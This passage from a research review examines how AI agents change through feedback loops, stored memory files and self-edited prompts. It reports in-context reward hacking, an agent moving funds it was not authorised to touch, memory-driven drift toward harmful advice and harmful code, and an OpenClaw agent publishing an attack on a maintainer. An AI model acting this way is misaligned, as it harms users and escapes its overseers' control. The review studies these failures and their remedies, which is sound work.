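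An experiment could measure compounding more directly by saving the meta agent after 0, 50, 100 and 150 iterations. Each saved version would get the same starting task agent, new task and computing budget, and would stay fixed while it improved the task agent. If the version from iteration 150 improved the task agent no more than the version from iteration 100 did, the system would have stopped getting better at making improvements, even if its own task score was still rising.

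### AI in AI research

A wider loop could avoid the limit of a fixed model. If AI systems help researchers develop the next model, that model may be better at helping with the one after it. This loop also includes people, computing hardware and long training runs, so its gain is much harder to measure.

AI companies have started to measure how much of their research and development their models do. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% six months earlier. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

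The share of a project's work that AI does doesn't determine how much faster the project goes. Suppose AI instantly does 26% of the work, while the other 74% takes as long as before. The project then runs 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If AI instead adds 35 hours of minor work that nobody would otherwise have done to every 100 hours of human work, it also does about 26% of the total, but the original work is no faster.

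The speedup also grows faster as the automated share rises. By the same calculation, if automated work takes no time, automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 90% increases it tenfold, and automating 99% increases it a hundredfold. Going from 90% to 99% could therefore matter more than all the earlier automation, even if progress over that range looks slow. But this assumes that the remaining work does not become harder and that researchers have enough computing power to run the additional experiments.

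In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam looks for evidence of faster progress and interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Anthropic's figures come from a different company and measure something else, so they are compatible with this finding. A model can do more of the routine work and still fail at the hardest research tasks, which may determine how soon the next model arrives.

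## Agents that read back what they have written

Even a model whose weights and surrounding program never change can be part of a feedback loop. Its behaviour depends on the text it receives as well as on its weights, and some of that text may be its own. If an agent posts to a web page, saves a file or adds a note to its memory, the same words can come back later as input. Let m be the stored text, u a new request, a the agent's action and r the feedback on that action. Then

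$$a_t=\pi(u_t,m_t)$$

$$m_{t+1}=g(m_t,a_t,r_t)$$

where π is the model and g is the procedure that updates the stored text. Both stay fixed, yet an agent that answers a question carefully in January may answer it carelessly in March, because m has changed.

### In-context reward hacking

This loop can occur within a single task. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, give the example of an agent that tries to increase engagement on Twitter. It can load its earlier tweets and rewrite them to be more controversial, which raises engagement but also makes the tweets more toxic. They call this pattern *in-context reward hacking*, where a model in use pursues a stated or implied goal and causes harmful side effects in the process.

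They describe two processes that lead to it. In *output refinement*, the model keeps revising its earlier output, such as the tweets. In *policy refinement*, it changes how it goes about the task. For example, an agent that gets an "insufficient funds" error while paying a bill might move money out of an account that nobody told it to touch.

A test on a fixed dataset misses both, because its inputs do not depend on the model's outputs. If each rewrite made a tweet 10% more toxic, one rewrite might look harmless, but ten would make it 2.6 times as toxic.

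Later work found related behaviour in models that companies had trained to be honest and harmless. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that GPT-4o, o1-preview and their smaller versions could learn to exploit flaws in a task's scoring by reflecting on earlier attempts, without any change to their weights. The feedback can also be wrong. *COBALT* (2026) describes a coding test in which some test cases are faulty and the model cannot edit them. If a test case expects 2 + 2 to equal 5, only an incorrect program will pass it, so a model that keeps revising until every test passes will break a working program.

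### Files that outlast a session

A bad revision within one conversation normally disappears with the conversation. *Persistent state* consists of files, memories or tools that an agent writes and that its program loads again in later sessions. OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own computers, keeps most of this state in plain text files:

| File | Contents | How it returns to the agent |
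|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Personality and guidelines for behaviour | The program loads it at startup |
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules | The program loads it at startup |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts, preferences and decisions | The program loads it in private sessions |
| Daily logs | Running notes | The agent reads them if it follows the default rules |
| HEARTBEAT.md | Instructions for scheduled work | A timer or other trigger wakes the agent |
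| Skills folder | Scripts and their documentation | The agent runs them when it needs them |

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which examined the June 2026 version of OpenClaw, reports that the model writes MEMORY.md and its other notes with ordinary file tools. The agent can also change which model a session uses, and it can edit SOUL.md if its operator has left write permission on. Scripts in the skills folder need particular care because they can run directly on the computer without the model inspecting them (*Your Agent, Their Asset*, 2026).

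One edit can therefore affect every later session. Suppose a user in a hurry asks for a short answer, and the agent writes in MEMORY.md that the user prefers short answers. Each private session now starts with that note. The user gets used to short answers and stops asking for detail, so nothing contradicts the note. *ASTELD* (2026) treats the same property as a security problem, because anyone who can get a line into SOUL.md or MEMORY.md can make a lasting change to the agent's behaviour.

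The agent partly chooses what it keeps. When a conversation becomes too long for the model's input, OpenClaw silently prompts the agent to write down anything worth keeping, then compresses the conversation. This loop is not always reliable. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes experiments in which agents' memory often failed to carry over properly between sessions. Poor memory makes an agent less useful but also gives it fewer opportunities to drift.

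### Learning the wrong lesson from success

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the term *misevolution* for harmful changes that arise from an agent's self-improvement without an attacker. They looked for it in the agent's model weights, memory, tools, and workflow (the way the system arranges its calls to the model).

In the main memory experiment, a coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and summarised the strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its input. Without them, it refused 99.4% of the requests and produced working harmful code for 0.6%. With them, it refused 54.4%, produced working harmful code for 20.6%, and did neither for the remaining 25%.

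The weights were identical in both conditions, so the added text must have caused the difference, but how it did so is less clear. The strategies may have encouraged the agent to complete every task, or any long passage about programming might have made refusals less likely. Giving the agent equally long notes on an unrelated subject would help separate these explanations.

Memory can also teach an agent to please whoever rates it. Shao and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent that learns from its records that refunds earn good ratings and starts offering them to people who haven't asked. A simplified version shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose customers give full marks to every refund but to only half of the other solutions. The agent saves the cases with full marks, and in the next round it copies cases at random from the latest batch. If p is the share of refunds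 in one round, the share in the next is

$$\frac{p}{p+0.5(1-p)}$$

Each round doubles the ratio of refunds to other solutions, so the share of refunds rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and then 78%. The formula is the same as in the urn model of police patrols, but the share rises much faster here because the ratings differ more and the agent discards its old records.

To test real models, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of actions with their ratings, followed by a new request. In the worst medical case, an agent whose past reassurances had been rated highly told someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. In more than 60% of cases, leading models copied highly rated actions even though this harmed the user or the business. More capable models were not necessarily safer, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did this most often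 and GPT-5 least.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated this test with 11 newer models and also tried a remedy, which was to add safety instructions to the prompt. These are the average percentages of unsafe answers, calculated from the results for each model:

| Field | No memory | Memory | Memory and safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
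| Sales | 48 | 81 | 54 |
| Customer service | 1 | 89 | 80 |
| Medicine | 0 | 64 | 55 |
| Finance | 1 | 32 | 24 |

The instructions worked well for some models in sales but made little difference elsewhere. GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers fell from 100% to zero in sales but stayed at 100% in customer service. Two models gave more unsafe sales answers with the instructions than without them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any field, with or without memory, so the problem is not inevitable. But the rates move in steps of ten points, which suggests only about ten requests per field, and a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged all the answers.

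Both studies supplied most of the records ready-made, so the results measure how a biased memory affects an agent, but not how often an agent would build one up by itself. Shao and colleagues did run one full loop, with 100 rounds of simulated customer service, and report similar results.

Tools were a weak point for every model. Shao and colleagues found that agents created and reused tools with possible security flaws in over 76% of cases. Liu and colleagues had agents build a tool for a harmless task, then gave them a similar but sensitive one. The agents reused the tool unsafely in 24 to 56% of cases. When agents searching online for code found a malicious repository, they used it 82 to 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted the biased memories, failed 40% of the time on the reuse test and 86% on the repository test. Liu and colleagues compare these figures with a rate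 of zero before the agents could accumulate tools, but that comparison is not very informative because an agent with no stored tools has none to reuse.

Safety also declined in the systems that retrained their own weights. Shao and colleagues tested one such system every ten steps over 200 steps and found a gradual downward trend. Stored text is easier to remove than a change in weights.

### Restoring one file

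Deleting the right text can still be harder than it looks. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave an agent a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty, then replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers. While the second description was in place, simulated users rewarded speed and confidence, and the agent decided what to remember about them. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories.

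The agent answered five difficult questions, such as whether to approve a vendor's contract, and another model scored how strongly each answer showed the decisive style:

| Self-description | Memory | Decisive style |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | Collected under the edited description | 7.0 |
| Original again | Collected under the edited description | 5.4 |

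About two thirds of the change survived:

$$\frac{5.4-2.0}{7.0-2.0}=0.68$$

Tallam had changed both the agent's description and its memories, but restored only the description. The memories recorded that users liked quick answers, so an agent that kept giving quick answers was using its memory as intended. The experiment also can't show that the edited description affected the outcome. An agent that kept the original description throughout and met the same impatient users might have stored the same preferences and also ended up at 5.4.

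Tallam ran a larger test on 18 April 2026 with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The memory this time was a fixed list of 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to the test questions or the edit. Tallam measured how far each answer was from the original agent's answer, instead of asking a model to judge the style. On a measure of meaning, the restored agents' answers were still about 80% as far from the original agent's as the answers of agents with both the edit and the memory.

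An unrelated list contains no information about the edit, so this result is hard to interpret as drift. Tallam acknowledges that any added text may change a model's answers. The list consisted of short answers, and GPT-4o mini's answers shrank from an average of 1,580 characters to 575 even after the file was restored. The test does show, for models from two companies, that restoring one file does not restore the whole input.

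### Rewriting the same instructions again and again

If an agent can edit its own instructions without limit, they might stabilize, keep growing, or drift. Stroganov (2026) tested this with six models in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*. Each model started with an empty system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation. It wrote a new version, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then either saved it or declared that it was finished. Some runs had no goal, some asked the model to make itself happier, and some asked it to make itself better. Each model did three runs under each of these conditions, for a total of 54 experiments and 3,727 test conversations.

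Stroganov then checked whether the new versions in the "better" runs really were better. The model answered one of its own test questions under the old and new prompts, and a judge picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. A choice counted only if the judge made it again with the answers in the opposite order.

| Model | Runs that stopped by choice | Drafts rejected | New version better | Worse | No reliable difference |
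|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

(Gemini-3 Pro was no longer available for the comparison.)

The model made more difference than the goal did, but most runs that continued did not run away. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 versions, and its prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words while the wording kept changing. Version 50 had the same eight sections as version 49, with words such as "Enhanced" changed to "Unbounded", and GPT-4o called this a remarkable evolution. None of the 20 comparisons showed a reliable difference in the answers.

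By contrast, when GPT-5.1 edited its prompts to make itself happier, they grew from about 400 words to between 900 and 2,800 as it kept adding permissions to feel good. In the "better" runs, the longer prompts often led to worse answers, and GPT-5.1 did not detect the decline. Even after the first edit, a self-written prompt beat an empty one in only 9 of 16 comparisons across the five models.

A model that reports that it is finished may also not have reached a stable point, since it might make more edits if it started again the next day. The Claude models tested each version more and rejected more drafts, which may be why they stopped, but the experiment did not vary the amount of testing separately.

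The values the models wrote down were fairly stable. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in all six, and none of the 134 prompts from the runs without a goal contained words about domination or deceiving people. This is reassuring only about the text, because Stroganov did not measure whether the models acted on it. The models also never interacted with outside users, so nothing in these experiments rewarded them for changing their values.

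*MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) puts agents under more pressure by placing them on a simulated grid where they must find water or die. All 25 agents run on Claude Haiku 4.5, and their personalities range from helpful to ruthless. Each agent has a fixed original profile and an editable copy. Once an agent has collected enough important memories, the program shows it both profiles and prompts it to say whether it has changed.

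Across nine runs of up to 300 steps, the agents added 111 moral boundaries to their profiles. The largest group, 27 of them, concerned self-deception; one was a promise not to pass off inaction as strategy. In a separate test, the researchers varied how many memories an agent needed before it could revise its profile. Five of 25 agents made revisions at the lowest threshold, two at the middle one and one at the highest. A higher threshold therefore damps revision, but there were too few revisions to tell whether it also affects what the agents write.

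Ng and colleagues caution that showing an agent two versions of itself may prompt a story about personal growth, and that the model's training may favour that kind of language. One person did much of the coding, the study had no comparison group of agents without personalities, and agents that died early had no chance to revise. The researchers also did not check whether an agent that promised not to deceive itself behaved any differently.

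### The matplotlib case

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a blog post criticising him by name and accusing him of gatekeeping. Shambaugh wrote publicly about the episode, and the agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The operator said they had neither told the agent to write the post nor read it beforehand. They also released the agent's SOUL.md, which included instructions to hold strong opinions, not to back down and to defend free speech.

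The rejected change and the blog post were public and are well documented, but the history of the file is not. The operator could not say which lines the agent had added or altered, and only assumed that some of the changes came from connecting it to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It is therefore unclear whether the agent made its own personality more aggressive by editing the file.

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites Shambaugh for "documented cases of personality drift and emergent hostile behavior". The hostile behaviour is documented, but a final copy of a file cannot show that its contents drifted. If the operator wrote the combative lines, the agent followed a person's instructions, but if the agent wrote them, its own edits may have contributed to the attack. Establishing that the lines caused the attack would still require running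 the agent with and without them.

### What happened on Moltbook

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* describes a study called the *Moltbook Illusion*, which found that agents' behaviour depended mainly on their SOUL.md files and not on social feedback. The paper also mentions reports of a lobster-themed religion and a manifesto, but the study's finding suggests that contact with other agents does not easily change an agent's personality. If it did, there should be many examples on Moltbook.

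*When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some leave the agent much more freedom than others. People also got around Moltbook's checks to run spam campaigns. A strange post there is therefore weak evidence that agents came up with the idea themselves.

*Form Without Function* (2026) found that agents hardly ever argued and that votes carried little information. The volume of posts and comments changed overnight when strict rules in the agents' instructions changed, but the agents largely ignored softer guidance. The agents' flattering tone and similar vocabulary stayed the same, which suggests that both came from the underlying models. Liu and colleagues also monitored OpenClaw agents on Moltbook and concluded that interacting there may not make the agents less safe.

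This is good evidence against agents readily absorbing one another's behaviour, but it does not rule out a slower loop through the files. If an agent reads a post, edits its SOUL.md and then follows the new version, a researcher who compares files with behaviour will correctly conclude that the file controls the behaviour but will miss the post's influence on the file. *Form Without Function* also limits its conclusion to agents without real goals or persistent memory. To detect the slower loop, researchers could give two copies of an agent the same files, let one read Moltbook and the other an equally long feed of unrelated text, and record every edit to the files for several months.

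### How well the remedies work

Making SOUL.md read-only is easy and prevents the agent from rewriting its own personality. But the agent can still learn much the same behavior through its memory, as it did in Tallam's first experiment. Locking every file would prevent this too, but the agent would then forget basic facts about its user, such as their name.

A version history lets people see and reverse drift, though it does not prevent it. In the matplotlib case, a record of each edit, with its date and author, could have shown who wrote which line. The history has to cover all the agent's files together. If the agent changes its personality file on Monday and the change influences ten notes it writes by Friday, undoing Monday's edit leaves the notes in place. People can also see when an agent has added a line about preferring quick answers, but it is harder to predict how the agent will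 act on that line in an emergency.

A full reset is the most certain of these remedies. A model with fixed weights that gets exactly its original input will behave as it originally did, apart from random variation. Regular resets also limit how far a deviation can grow. If each session increased it by 5%, it would be 131 times as large after 100 sessions, but with a reset every ten sessions it would peak at about 1.6 times its starting size. However, a reset also erases everything useful the agent has learned, and the same users may teach it the same bad habits again. Nor does it remove blog posts the agent has published or emails it has sent, which may return to the agent as input, for example when it next searches the web.

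Before choosing a remedy, developers need to know which stored text is causing the problem. *ZoneClaw* (2026) uses a suitable design to study attacks on OpenClaw's memory. An agent completes one task, and then a new copy starts with the saved files but none of the earlier conversation, so any lasting influence must come through the files. The agent can't alter the program that checks the result. The same design would work for studying drift without an attacker, and passing on one file at a time would show which files matter.

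Only testing over many rounds can catch changes that build up slowly, but it takes more questions than researchers have tended to use. Shao and colleagues tested their customer service agent every ten rounds with ten questions, so one different answer moved the unsafe rate by ten percentage points. Reliably detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 200 questions at each of two time points. The test conversations must also stay out of the agent's memory, because otherwise they become part of the feedback loop being measured.
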